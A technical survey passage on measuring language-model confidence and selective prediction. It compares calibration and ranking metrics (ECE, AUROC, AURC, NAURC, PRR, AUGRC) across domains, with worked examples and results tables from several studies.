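In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence both before reasoning and after answering. The reward for the first estimate depended on how close it was to the model's success rate over several attempts at the question. The reward for the second depended on whether the particular answer was right. The training questions were 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers.

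They then tested the second estimate on similar maths problems and on three unfamiliar datasets: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (short factual questions that are very hard for these models).

| Model and test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 |
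| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.669 |
| 30B, maths | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

The 30B model's ECE was five times as high on TriviaQA as on maths, but its AUROC was also higher. Its stated confidence was less accurate as a probability but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, its ECE barely changed, but its AUROC fell.

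Calibration was worst on SimpleQA, where both models got only about one answer in 20 right. It was far worse when training rewarded only right answers and not calibration. The 30B model trained this way had an ECE of 0.942 on SimpleQA, about what it would have if it stated 99% confidence in every answer.

One of the comparison methods shows how misleading a low ECE on familiar questions can be. CoCA-lite, a simplified version of an earlier method, asks for confidence only before the model answers. With the 30B model, its results were:

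| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 0.190 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.183 | 0.495 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.756 | 0.487 |

The model would get these ECEs, to within rounding, if it gave every answer a confidence of about 80.5%, and the published Brier scores match that constant too. Finlay and colleagues also suspect a nearly constant score on the maths questions. That score looked well calibrated only because about 83% of the answers were right. Confidence stayed the same when accuracy fell to 5%.

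Good calibration on familiar questions did not predict good calibration elsewhere, even when the confidence scores varied. Finlay and colleagues trained another version of the 7B model with the targets for the two confidence estimates swapped. Its ECE was slightly better than the main version's on maths (0.024 compared with 0.028) but much worse on SimpleQA (0.529 compared with 0.296).

The maths results are probably a little optimistic, because Finlay and colleagues used the same maths test questions to choose which stage of training to report. They did not use the unfamiliar datasets for this choice, so part of the increase in ECE outside maths may come from the selection. However, the increases on SimpleQA are much too large for that to be the main cause.

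Other methods of obtaining confidence also often have trouble in new domains. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes worked reasonably well on new datasets within the same domain, particularly in maths, but not consistently across domains, such as from factual questions to maths. In forecasting, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tested standard recalibration methods on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction platform that the recalibration data did not cover. These methods increased ECE, but a more flexible calibrator did better.

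Developers publish little evidence either way about the most capable models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None reported calibration, even on familiar questions, although all gave results on dozens of other benchmarks. The GPT-4 report had included calibration, and showed that training on human feedback made it worse.

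## Why the metrics disagree when base accuracy falls

A 90% accuracy target is lenient for a model that is right 80% of the time and very strict for one that is right 40% of the time. Some confidence scores are good at meeting lenient targets but poor at meeting strict ones. When base accuracy falls in a new domain, the ranking of two abstention methods by coverage at a target accuracy can therefore reverse, even if each method's AUROC and their ranking by AURC stay the same.

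### The condition for meeting a target

Let T be the share of the right answers that a system accepts at some threshold, and F the share of the wrong answers that it accepts. These are the two quantities on the ROC curve, written u and v earlier. As shares of all questions, the accepted right answers are aT and the accepted wrong answers are (1 − a)F, so

selective accuracy = aT / (aT + (1 − a)F).

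The system meets a target accuracy t if this is at least t. Rearranging gives

T/F ≥ t(1 − a) / ((1 − t)a).

The left side depends on the ranking and the threshold, and the right side depends only on the target and the base accuracy. With a 90% target and 80% base accuracy, the right side is 2.25, so the system has to accept right answers at 2.25 times the rate it accepts wrong ones. At 40% base accuracy, the required ratio rises to 13.5.

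The next table applies the formula to base accuracies from the 2020 experiment by Kamath and colleagues.

| Test questions | Base accuracy | T/F needed for 80% accuracy | T/F needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD alone | 81.0% | 0.94 | 2.1 |
| Mixture with average base accuracy | 59.9% | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| TriviaQA alone | 48.4% | 4.3 | 9.6 |
| SearchQA alone | 18.0% | 18 | 41 |

Accepting every answer gives a T/F of 1, so a requirement below 1 means that the system doesn't need to abstain at all.

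On an ROC plot, the system meets the target wherever its curve is on or above a straight line from the origin whose slope is the required T/F. Coverage at the target accuracy is the coverage at the last point on the curve that meets the target. As base accuracy falls, the line gets steeper and this point moves down the curve towards the most confident answers. If the line is steep enough, the whole curve lies below it and coverage is zero.

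In the ten-answer list, where base accuracy is 60%, an 80% target requires a T/F of at least 2.67. The top six answers include five of the six right ones and one of the four wrong ones, so their T/F is 3.33, and no larger group reaches 2.67. If base accuracy fell to 30% while the score distributions of right and wrong answers stayed the same, the target would require a T/F of at least 9.33. Only the answers ranked above the first wrong one would meet it. Coverage at 80% accuracy would fall from 60% to 10%, while AUROC would stay at 0.79.

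A fall in base accuracy raises the required T/F, just as a stricter target does. Reaching 90% accuracy from a base of 40% takes the same T/F as reaching 98.2% from a base of 80%. In the visual question answering results, three confidence scores had nearly the same coverage at 20% risk, but their coverage differed more than twofold at 1% risk. A harder domain can expose such a difference even if the target stays the same.

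### Two methods that swap places

Suppose two methods score the same answers. Method A puts 30% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones in a high-confidence group. Method B puts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones in its group. Each method orders answers at random within its high-confidence group and within the remainder.

A's ROC curve then joins the points (0, 0), (0.02, 0.30) and (1, 1), where F is the first coordinate, and B's joins (0, 0), (0.2, 0.8) and (1, 1). The area under the curve is 0.64 for A and 0.80 for B. A is very reliable about a small set of answers and nearly uninformative about the rest, while B is moderately reliable about most answers.

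At a base accuracy of 80%, a target accuracy of 90% requires a T/F of 2.25. B's curve follows T = 0.75 + 0.25F beyond its high-confidence group, and meets the line T = 2.25F at F = 0.375 and T = 0.844. Coverage at that point is 0.8 × 0.844 + 0.2 × 0.375, or 75%. The same calculation for A gives F = 0.186, T = 0.419 and a coverage of 37%.

Suppose base accuracy falls to 40% while the score distributions stay fixed. The required T/F rises to 13.5. The highest T/F that B reaches at any threshold is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it cannot meet the target and its coverage is zero. A reaches 0.30/0.02 = 15, just above the requirement, so it can answer 13% of questions.

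| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at either base accuracy | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| AURC, base accuracy 80% | 0.116 | 0.084 |
| AURC, base accuracy 40% | 0.443 | 0.389 |
| Coverage at 90% accuracy, base accuracy 80% | 37% | 75% |
| Coverage at 90% accuracy, base accuracy 40% | 13% | 0% |

B has the better AUROC and AURC in both domains, but in the harder domain an operator who needs 90% accuracy can use only A.

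As base accuracy falls, B's coverage shrinks from 75% to 62%, then drops abruptly to zero when base accuracy falls below 69.2%, because the required T/F then exceeds 4. A's coverage drops to zero in the same way at a base accuracy of 37.5%. A test in one new domain could therefore mislead about another domain that is only slightly harder.

The ROC curves of A and B cross where both methods accept about 35% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong ones. A is better at stricter thresholds, and B is better at more lenient ones. At a base accuracy of 80%, the crossing is at 30% coverage and 94% selective accuracy. At a base accuracy of 40%, it is at 19% coverage and 73% selective accuracy. A 90% target is below the crossing accuracy in the easier domain and above it in the harder one, so B has higher coverage in the easier domain and A has higher coverage in the harder one. With a 70% target,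 B would still have higher coverage in the harder domain, at 46% against 21%.

The AURC ranking of A and B is the same in both domains because AURC averages risk over all coverages, and A has the lower risk only up to 30% coverage in the easier domain and 19% in the harder one.

ECE depends on the confidence values, which the ROC curves do not determine. Suppose both methods were calibrated in the easier domain, with confidence of about 98% for A's high-confidence group and 74% for its other answers, and 94% and 50% for the same groups in B. In the harder domain, accuracy in these groups falls to 91% and 32% for A, and to 73% and 14% for B. ECE rises from zero to 0.37 for A and 0.29 for B, so B also scores better on ECE, even though only A can meet the target accuracy.

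### When one method is better at every threshold

Reversals like this one cannot happen if one method's curve is better everywhere. This follows from the theorem by Ding and colleagues that, when two systems are equally accurate, one's ROC curve is at least as high as the other's everywhere exactly when its risk-coverage curve is at least as low everywhere.

At any given coverage, two systems with the same base accuracy accept the same number of answers, so the one with lower risk accepts more right answers and fewer wrong ones. It therefore has a higher T and a lower F. Since a ROC curve never goes down as F increases, a system with lower risk at every coverage has the higher ROC curve throughout.

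Conversely, the higher of two ROC curves has lower risk at a given coverage. The points with that coverage form a downward-sloping line on the ROC plot, and the higher curve meets this line further up and to the left, where T is higher and F is lower.

If one method dominates another of equal accuracy, its AUROC, AURC, coverage at every target accuracy and risk at every coverage are at least as good. When two methods rank the same answers, two of these scores can therefore disagree about which method is better only if the methods' curves cross. Even then, one method may be better on every score that the researchers report.

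If the score distributions stay fixed, a method that dominates in the training domain also dominates in the new one, however far accuracy falls. This assumption often fails in practice. For example, the AUROC of the probes for program correctness fell on a new programming language. Even so, ROC curves from the training domain are useful, because if two methods' curves cross there, the better method may depend on how hard the new domain is.

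The theorem doesn't cover ECE, which depends on the confidence values themselves. It also requires equal accuracy, so it doesn't apply to Ding and colleagues' altered DenseNet classifiers, whose AUROC improved as their AURC worsened.

### Reversals in the 2020 results

Kamath and colleagues report AURC, coverage at 80% accuracy and coverage at 90% accuracy for 12 confidence scores on the SQuAD-trained model, including versions of the calibrator with some inputs removed. AURC and coverage at 80% rank the 12 scores in the same order. Coverage at 90% orders two of the 66 pairs differently, and in one of those the difference in coverage is only 0.01 points. Most of the 12 scores use the same model probabilities, so their risk-coverage curves probably have similar shapes and are less likely to cross.

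Comparing each of these 12 with each of the three scores for models retrained on a known domain gives another 36 pairs, three of which contain a reversal. The table shows the one substantial reversal on the SQuAD-trained model and one of the three with a retrained model.

| Confidence score | Answering model trained on | AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
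| Test-time dropout, variance | SQuAD | 28.13 | 24.50% | 15.40% |
| Calibrator without model probabilities | SQuAD | 26.41 | 24.57% | 0.08% |
| Test-time dropout, mean probability | SQuAD and known domain | 17.72 | 59.60% | 30.40% |
| Calibrator with dropout features, trained on SQuAD only | SQuAD | 17.84 | 58.35% | 34.27% |

Dropout variance and the calibrator without model probabilities rank the same set of answers. With thresholds set for 80% accuracy, each accepts roughly 33% of the right answers and 12% of the wrong ones. At stricter thresholds, dropout variance is much better. The calibrator has the lower AURC, so it must be better at more lenient ones.

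The T/F condition helps explain why this calibrator almost never reaches 90% accuracy. The calibrator probably does little more than recognise passages like SQuAD's. A perfect SQuAD detector, which accepted every SQuAD question and no others, would accept about 68% of the right answers and 24% of the wrong ones, a T/F of 2.8. On a mixture with average base accuracy, an 80% target needs a T/F of 2.7 and a 90% target needs 6.0, so even the perfect detector would only just reach 80% and would fall far short of 90%.

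All the published figures are averages over several mixed test sets. One score may have dominated on some mixtures and the other on the rest, which could produce the same averages without any curves crossing. The averages also don't show whether the scores' ranking changed between the TriviaQA mixture, where base accuracy was 65%, and the SearchQA mixture, where it was 49%.

The lower half of the table compares different answering models, so a reversal there doesn't require crossing curves. The retrained model's base accuracy on the mixtures is about 61.4%, compared with 59.9% for the SQuAD-trained model. At the 80% target, the retrained model with mean dropout accepts roughly 77.6% of its right answers and 30.9% of its wrong ones. The calibrator accepts 77.9% and 29.1%, which is slightly better on both counts, but its coverage is 1.25 points lower because the SQuAD-trained model gives fewer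 right answers and more wrong ones. At the 90% target, the calibrator's better ranking outweighs this disadvantage, and its coverage is almost four points higher.

### The best method can change with the domain

A method that leads in one domain can also lose its lead in another on the same metric. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, measured AURC for several confidence methods with BERT-base models on 17 datasets. The table shows their results for a model trained on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Label smoothing is a training method that discourages extreme probabilities.

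| Confidence score | AURC, training domain | AURC, new domains | AURC, adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 5.47 | 16.48 | 28.39 |
| Test-time dropout, 30 runs | 4.92 | 16.18 | 29.18 |
| Label smoothing | 5.18 | 16.94 | 28.55 |
| Calibrator | 5.16 | 14.16 | 29.57 |

Test-time dropout performs best in the training domain, the calibrator in the new domains, and MaxProb on the adversarial tests. The calibrator and MaxProb rank the same answers, so the accuracy of those answers cannot explain why one does better than the other on a given test. Dropout and label smoothing can change the answers, and therefore their accuracy. Varshney and colleagues attribute part of dropout's decline on the adversarial tests to the poor accuracy of its individual runs.

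The order was more stable in question answering. With a model trained on SQuAD, dropout had the lowest AURC on SQuAD (6.00, against 6.71 for MaxProb) and the lowest average AURC on five other question answering datasets (44.35, against 46.73). The calibrator averaged 45.93 on those five, a small gain over MaxProb. This agrees with the 2020 finding that the calibrator has little advantage when all the questions come from one new domain, although here the calibrator was trained only on SQuAD.

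### Language models on easier and harder questions

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, tested PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, on two sets of questions without passages. PaLM was right on 72.5% of TriviaQA questions and 51.7% of the unambiguous questions from Natural Questions. They compared four confidence scores on the same answers:

- Likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer.
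- Repetition is the share of ten sampled answers that match the main answer.
- Diversity gives higher confidence when the ten samples contain fewer different answers.
- Self-verification is a form of P(True), in which the model checks its own answer.

| Confidence score | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, Natural Questions | Coverage at 80%, TriviaQA | Coverage at 80%, Natural Questions |
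|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.826 | 0.843 | 0.205 | 0.141 | 87.6% | 44.2% |
| Diversity | 0.829 | 0.814 | 0.080 | 0.152 | 88.1% | 44.8% |
| Repetition | 0.844 | 0.830 | 0.052 | 0.103 | 88.1% | 45.4% |
| Self-verification | 0.740 | 0.712 | 0.199 | 0.242 | 81.8% | 9.0% |

Self-verification shows the effect of a stricter requirement most clearly. Its AUROC was only slightly lower on Natural Questions, but its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 81.8% to 9.0%, because the T/F needed rose from 1.5 to 3.7 and self-verification could reach 3.7 only for a small group of answers. The coverage gap between self-verification and repetition grew from 6.3 to 36.4 points, while the AUROC gap grew only from 0.104 to 0.118.

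Likelihood had better AUROC and ECE on the harder dataset, although its coverage halved. ECE probably improved because likelihood was underconfident. The probability of a whole answer is a product of many word probabilities, so it tends to be too low, and when accuracy falls, it can move closer to confidence.

On Natural Questions, the four scores rank differently under each of the three metrics. Likelihood has the best AUROC, while repetition has the best ECE and coverage. Diversity is ahead of likelihood on coverage but behind it on ECE. But likelihood, diversity and repetition are within 1.2 points of each other on coverage, so their order could easily change with another sample of questions. Repetition can take only 11 values, so it is also somewhat uncertain how ties affect its coverage.

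The two datasets are not a clean test of domain shift. Cole and colleagues gave PaLM four example questions from the same dataset on which they tested it, and the two datasets' questions differ in more than difficulty.

### Reversals among the least confident answers

When base accuracy is close to the target, a system needs to withhold only a few answers, so its performance depends on the lower end of the ranking. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, found reversals there in tests of eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. In function calling, a language model responds to a request by writing a call to software, such as a command to look up an event. The call is correct if it matches a reference after both are parsed.

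The table gives average results on a combination of four tasks. Whole-call probability is likelihood applied to the function call. The choice-token version leaves out tokens that the syntax dictates. The least-likely-token score is the lowest token probability in the call. Sample agreement, a form of semantic entropy, measures how much ten sampled calls vary in meaning.

The rescaled AURC is 0 for the best possible ranking and 1 for a random one. Error reduction compares the score with the best possible ranking as the system rejects from 0% up to 30% or 50% of calls, and a value of 1 means the score does as well as that ranking. The calibration error is a smoothed form of ECE. It doesn't apply to sample agreement, which is measured by entropy, because entropy is not a probability.

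| Confidence score | AUROC | Rescaled AURC | Error reduction, up to 30% rejected | Error reduction, up to 50% rejected | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-call probability | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.147 |
| Choice tokens only | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.091 |
| Least likely token | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.075 |
| Sample agreement | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.45 | – |

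Whole-call probability has a better AUROC than sample agreement, but sample agreement does better when the system rejects up to 30% of calls. At up to 50%, whole-call probability is slightly ahead again. Ye and colleagues explain that AUROC covers the whole ranking, including thresholds no deployed system would use, whereas the 30% measure depends only on the least confident calls.

Sample agreement also has a better AUROC than the least likely token but a worse rescaled AURC. Many sampled calls are identical in meaning because the models assign tokens an average probability of 0.97. When all ten samples agree, entropy is zero whether the call is right or wrong. Sample agreement therefore probably identifies doubtful calls well but does little to rank the confident ones, where errors add the most to AURC.

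The least-likely-token score has the lowest calibration error but the worst result in both rejection columns. An operator who chooses a score by calibration would therefore pick the one that removes the fewest errors at these rejection rates.

The differences between whole-call probability and sample agreement are small. In a paired test over the eight models, the difference in AUROC on the combined tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Sample agreement did better at 30% on all eight sets of requests that the models could fulfil, but these sets overlap, so the eight results are not independent. When Ye and colleagues added requests that the available functions could not fulfil, whole-call probability was better at 30% too.

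### Calibration and ranking on unfamiliar datasets

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* reports accuracy, ECE and AUROC for language models trained on HotpotQA and tested on it and three unfamiliar datasets. It compares the original models with versions trained by four methods. Rewarding Doubt (RD) and RLCR train a model to state its confidence. RLVR rewards only right answers. Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR) also rewards sampled answers for agreeing when right and differing when wrong. For RLVR, CSR and the original models, confidence comes from agreement among sampled answers.

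There are 12 combinations of model and dataset, and in five of them the method with the lowest ECE did not have the highest AUROC. Four of those five involve unfamiliar datasets, and three of the four are in this table:

| Model and dataset | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MS MARCO | RD | 29.7% | 0.101 | 0.653 |
| Qwen, MS MARCO | CSR | 31.4% | 0.156 | 0.800 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | RLCR | 63.1% | 0.061 | 0.691 |
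| Mistral, TriviaQA | CSR | 67.0% | 0.075 | 0.853 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | Original model | 41.9% | 0.151 | 0.704 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | RD | 19.3% | 0.140 | 0.790 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | CSR | 42.7% | 0.097 | 0.761 |

RD with Qwen on MS MARCO and RLCR with Mistral on TriviaQA each had the best ECE and the worst AUROC of the five methods. CSR had similar or higher accuracy in both cases, so its better ranking did not come with a loss of correct answers.

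With Mistral on NQ-Open, RD had the best AUROC but got fewer than half as many answers right as the original model. To reach 80% accuracy, RD would need a T/F of 16.7, compared with 5.6 for the original model. Even with a perfect ranking, RD's coverage at 80% accuracy could not exceed 24%, compared with 52% for the original model. RD might still answer more questions at that accuracy if its most confident answers are much more reliable than the original model's, but AUROC doesn't show whether they are.

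An unfamiliar dataset can be easier than a familiar one. The original Mistral model answered 24.6% of HotpotQA questions and 67.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly, so the T/F it needs for 80% accuracy falls from 12.3 on HotpotQA to 1.9 on TriviaQA.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) compares two abstention rules for language models that make decisions, one based on uncertainty and the other on a monitor designed to detect shifts, with a risk limit of 10%. In each comparison, both rules use the same underlying model, so accuracy and ECE are the same for both and cannot be used to choose between them. The uncertainty rule had higher coverage with one model (37.9% compared with 33.3%), and the monitor had higher coverage with another (60.1% compared with 55.8%). The monitor's coverage varied by about seven points between training runs with both models, so the change of order may be due to chance.

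### What each metric depends on

Researchers choose between these metrics partly by what they want to hold constant. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) holds the answers constant and compares stated confidence with token probabilities. AUROC and AURC suit this comparison better than ECE because a token score is not necessarily the probability that an answer is right. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses AURC as its main metric because ECE evaluates constant scores poorly.

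*Operadic consistency* (2026) reports AUROC and the area under the accuracy-coverage curve (one minus AURC). *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) replaces ECE with the average gap between an operator's target risk and the resulting risk, because it focuses on particular risk limits.

In the table, a is base accuracy, t is the target accuracy and c is the chosen coverage. The AUROC entry on base accuracy assumes fixed score distributions.

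| Metric | Changes with base accuracy | Part of the ranking that matters | Depends on confidence values | Random scores | Best possible ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | yes | all of it, with most weight on confident errors | no | 1 − a | 1 − a + a ln a |
| Coverage at target accuracy t | yes, sometimes abruptly | the last point that meets the target | no | 100% if a ≥ t, otherwise near zero | a/t, up to 100% |
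| Risk at coverage c | yes | which answers are in the top share c | no | 1 − a | 1 − a/c, or zero if c ≤ a |
| AUROC | no | all pairs of right and wrong answers equally | no | 0.5 | 1 |
| ECE | yes, unless confidence changes to match | none | yes, and on the bins | zero if calibrated | zero only if confidence is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones |

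## Attempts to remove base accuracy from the score

AURC depends on base accuracy as well as on how well the confidence scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Researchers who want to compare confidence scores across domains, or across models of different accuracy, therefore need to separate the two. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) point out that a metric that also reflects accuracy makes confidence scores hard to improve, because a developer can't tell whether the scores or the accuracy changed. AUROC avoids this problem but weights errors differently from AURC, so several researchers have tried to correct AURC instead.

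### E-AURC: subtracting the best possible value

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed excess AURC (E-AURC) in 2018, in the same paper as AURC. E-AURC is the AURC minus the lowest AURC that any ranking of the same answers could have. For the ten-answer list, that is 0.222 − 0.113, or 0.109. A perfect ranking has an E-AURC of zero whatever the base accuracy.

This correction is enough to reverse the order of the two models in the stock-market example from the discussion of AUROC. The model with 95% accuracy and constant confidence had a better AURC than the model with 40% accuracy and a perfect ranking, but its E-AURC is worse (0.049 versus 0).

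The correction fails for poor rankings. Galil and colleagues show this with two models that give every answer the same confidence, so neither ranks its answers. One is right 20% of the time and the other 80%. Their AURCs are 0.8 and 0.2. Subtracting the best possible values for those accuracies, about 0.48 and 0.02, leaves E-AURCs of about 0.32 and 0.18, so the more accurate model looks much better at ranking.

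The formula for the best possible value shows where the difference comes from. An uninformative score has an AURC of 1 − a, so its E-AURC is

(1 − a) − (1 − a + a ln a) = −a ln a.

With random confidence scores, E-AURC is zero at 100% accuracy, rises to 0.368 when accuracy is about 37%, and then falls back towards zero as accuracy drops further. In the 2020 experiment, random scores would have an E-AURC of 0.171 on SQuAD alone, 0.351 on TriviaQA and 0.309 on SearchQA. A more accurate model doesn't always get a better E-AURC. With random scores, E-AURC is 0.150 at 5% accuracy, which is better than the 0.179 at 80%.

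### NAURC: dividing by the gap between random and best

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, propose dividing E-AURC by the E-AURC of a random ranking. The result is normalised AURC (NAURC):

NAURC = (AURC − best possible AURC) / (random AURC − best possible AURC)

NAURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, so both of Galil and colleagues' uninformative models score 1. A value above 1 means the ranking is worse than random. For the ten-answer list, NAURC is 0.109/0.287, or 0.38.

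Cattelan and Silva considered AUROC for the same purpose but wanted a metric that improves when AURC improves. They were tuning confidence scores for selective prediction, and the settings with the best AUROC don't necessarily have the best AURC. For a fixed set of answers, NAURC rescales AURC, so the same settings are best for both.

The next table shows the results of Kamath and colleagues with both corrections applied. AURC and E-AURC are on the percentage scale. The retrained model is the one whose training data included a sample from the known domain.

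| Answering model | Confidence score | AURC | E-AURC | NAURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-trained | MaxProb | 20.54 | 10.90 | 0.36 |
| SQuAD-trained | Calibrator | 18.47 | 8.83 | 0.29 |
| SQuAD-trained | Calibrator with dropout features, trained on SQuAD only | 17.84 | 8.20 | 0.27 |
| Retrained | MaxProb | 19.61 | 10.78 | 0.36 |
| Retrained | Test-time dropout, mean probability | 17.72 | 8.89 | 0.30 |

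MaxProb's NAURC is 0.36 with either answering model, which fits the earlier finding that retraining hardly changed how well MaxProb ranked answers. The calibrator lowered NAURC by 0.07 without changing any answers.

Of the two systems that use dropout, the retrained model with mean dropout has the slightly lower AURC, but the SQuAD-only calibrator has the lower NAURC, 0.27 compared with 0.30.

These NAURCs are ratios of averages, because Kamath and colleagues report averages over their test sets. Such a ratio equals a weighted average of the mixtures' separate NAURCs, with each weight proportional to the gap between that mixture's random and best possible values. For the SQuAD-trained model, the SearchQA mixture has a weight of about 23% and the TriviaQA mixture about 19%, instead of 20% each. Equal weights would therefore be unlikely to reverse a difference of 0.03.

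### Does NAURC still depend on accuracy?

Cattelan and Silva tested NAURC on 84 ImageNet classifiers. They kept each classifier's predictions but tried other ways to calculate confidence from its raw scores, choosing the settings on 5,000 held-out images. This lowered the NAURC of EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate model, from 0.44 with MaxProb to 0.17. It did not help VGG16, an older and less accurate model, whose NAURC with MaxProb was already 0.18. The accurate model's much worse ranking with MaxProb therefore came mostly from how its confidence was calculated. Comparing AURCs instead would have mixed this problem with the difference in accuracy.

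After tuning, the more accurate classifiers still tended to have better NAURCs. Cattelan and Silva take this to mean that more accurate classifiers are also better at predicting their own failures. They also tested the classifiers on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of similar images on which accuracy is lower. NAURC was worse for every model, although the order of the models hardly changed (the correlation between their old and new values was 0.983). They attribute the decline to the drop in accuracy.

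Part of the decline may come from the formula. Methods A and B, the invented pair whose ROC curves cross, make it possible to check, because their score distributions stay fixed as base accuracy falls from 80% to 40%:

| Metric | A at 80% | A at 40% | B at 80% | B at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| E-AURC | 0.095 | 0.210 | 0.063 | 0.155 |
| NAURC | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

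Both methods separate right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before, but their NAURCs get worse. Normalising holds the values for perfect and random rankings constant, but the values in between can still change with base accuracy. A small rise in NAURC in a harder domain is therefore weak evidence that the confidence score has deteriorated. AUROC would help to show whether it has, because it doesn't change if only the base accuracy does.

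### The prediction-rejection ratio

Research on language models also uses the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much of the achievable reduction in error a confidence score delivers. Ye and colleagues report it alongside NAURC in their work on function calling, where the two appeared earlier as error reduction and rescaled AURC. Their definition starts from a curve of the error rate among the remaining answers as the system rejects more and more of them. If the system may reject up to a share k of its answers, then

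PRR at k = (area for random rejection − area for the score) / (area for random rejection − area for the best possible ranking),

with each area measured from no rejection up to k. Random rejection scores 0 and the best possible ranking scores 1.

Over the full range of rejection, these areas are the AURCs of the three rankings, so PRR is 1 − NAURC. A PRR with a limit of 30% adds information because it ignores the order of the most confident 70% of answers and counts them only in the total. On the ten-answer list, with straight lines between the points, PRR at 30% is about 0.79. The system first rejects two wrong answers, as a perfect ranking would, and then a right one. The full-range value is lower, at 0.62, mainly because of the wrong answer at rank 3.

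Ye and colleagues found an improvement with PRR that they did not find with AUROC. Leaving out the tokens dictated by syntax improved the PRR of whole-call probability on all ten of their task sets, with limits of both 30% and 50%. The typical change in AUROC was small, positive on some sets and negative on others, and never statistically significant. They suggest that leaving out these tokens mostly improved the order of the least confident calls. Because the ten sets share many requests, these results are weaker evidence than ten independent improvements would be.

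They also included a deliberately naive confidence score, the length of the function call. Its NAURC was 0.72 on the four combined tasks but 1.09 after they added requests that the available functions could not fulfil. An NAURC above 1 means the confidence score did worse than random, and readers can tell this without knowing the models' accuracy.

### AUGRC: counting errors among all questions

Traub and colleagues replace risk with generalised risk, which is the number of wrong answers shown divided by the number of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. It equals coverage multiplied by ordinary risk. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the average generalised risk over all coverages.

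On the ten-answer list, generalised risk rises by 0.1 at each wrong answer and ends at 0.4. A right answer leaves it unchanged, so the curve never falls. The area under it is 0.130, compared with 0.200 for a random ranking and 0.080 for the best possible one.

When each answer is simply right or wrong, Traub and colleagues show that

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

To see why, draw one answer at random and set the threshold at its confidence. Then draw a second answer, also at random. AUGRC is the chance that the second answer is wrong and the system shows it. This can happen in two ways:

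- The first answer is right and the second is wrong, with probability a(1 − a), and the wrong one has the higher confidence, with probability 1 − AUROC. This gives the first term.
- Both answers are wrong, with probability (1 − a)², and the second has the higher confidence, which happens half the time. This gives the second term.

For the ten-answer list, the terms are 0.050 and 0.080. Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the chance that two random answers are either both wrong or in the wrong order, but that chance is twice the formula's result.

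Better ranking can reduce only the first term. The second depends on accuracy alone and is the lowest AUGRC any ranking could achieve. Raising either AUROC or accuracy while the other stays the same always improves AUGRC. Traub and colleagues consider this a minimum requirement for a metric of this kind, and AURC doesn't satisfy it.

AUGRC doesn't remove base accuracy, and it wasn't designed to. At 80% accuracy, a random ranking has an AUGRC of 0.10. At 40%, even a perfect ranking has a worse score, 0.18. Like AURC, AUGRC therefore needs a correction before it can be used to compare rankings across domains. The NAURC correction subtracts the best possible value and divides by the gap between random and best. Applied to AUGRC, it gives 2 × (1 − AUROC), so the corrected score carries the same information as AUROC.

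The choice between ordinary and generalised risk also affects the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). Traub and colleagues note that curves used by Malinin and Gales, whom Ye and colleagues cite for PRR, correspond to generalised risk. A ratio calculated from such curves over the full range would be 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0.58 for the ten-answer list, compared with 0.62 from ordinary risk. A paper that reports PRR should state whether it divides the errors among the remaining answers by the number of remaining answers or by the total number of answers.

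*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses AUGRC to choose between models and explains how to calculate it on a finite test set. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines gives the 0.130 for the ten-answer list, whereas averaging the ten values of generalised risk gives 0.150. The difference is the error rate divided by twice the number of questions, so it is slightly larger for the less accurate of two models and can change their ranking. With 8,000 questions, it is negligible unless the models are almost equal.

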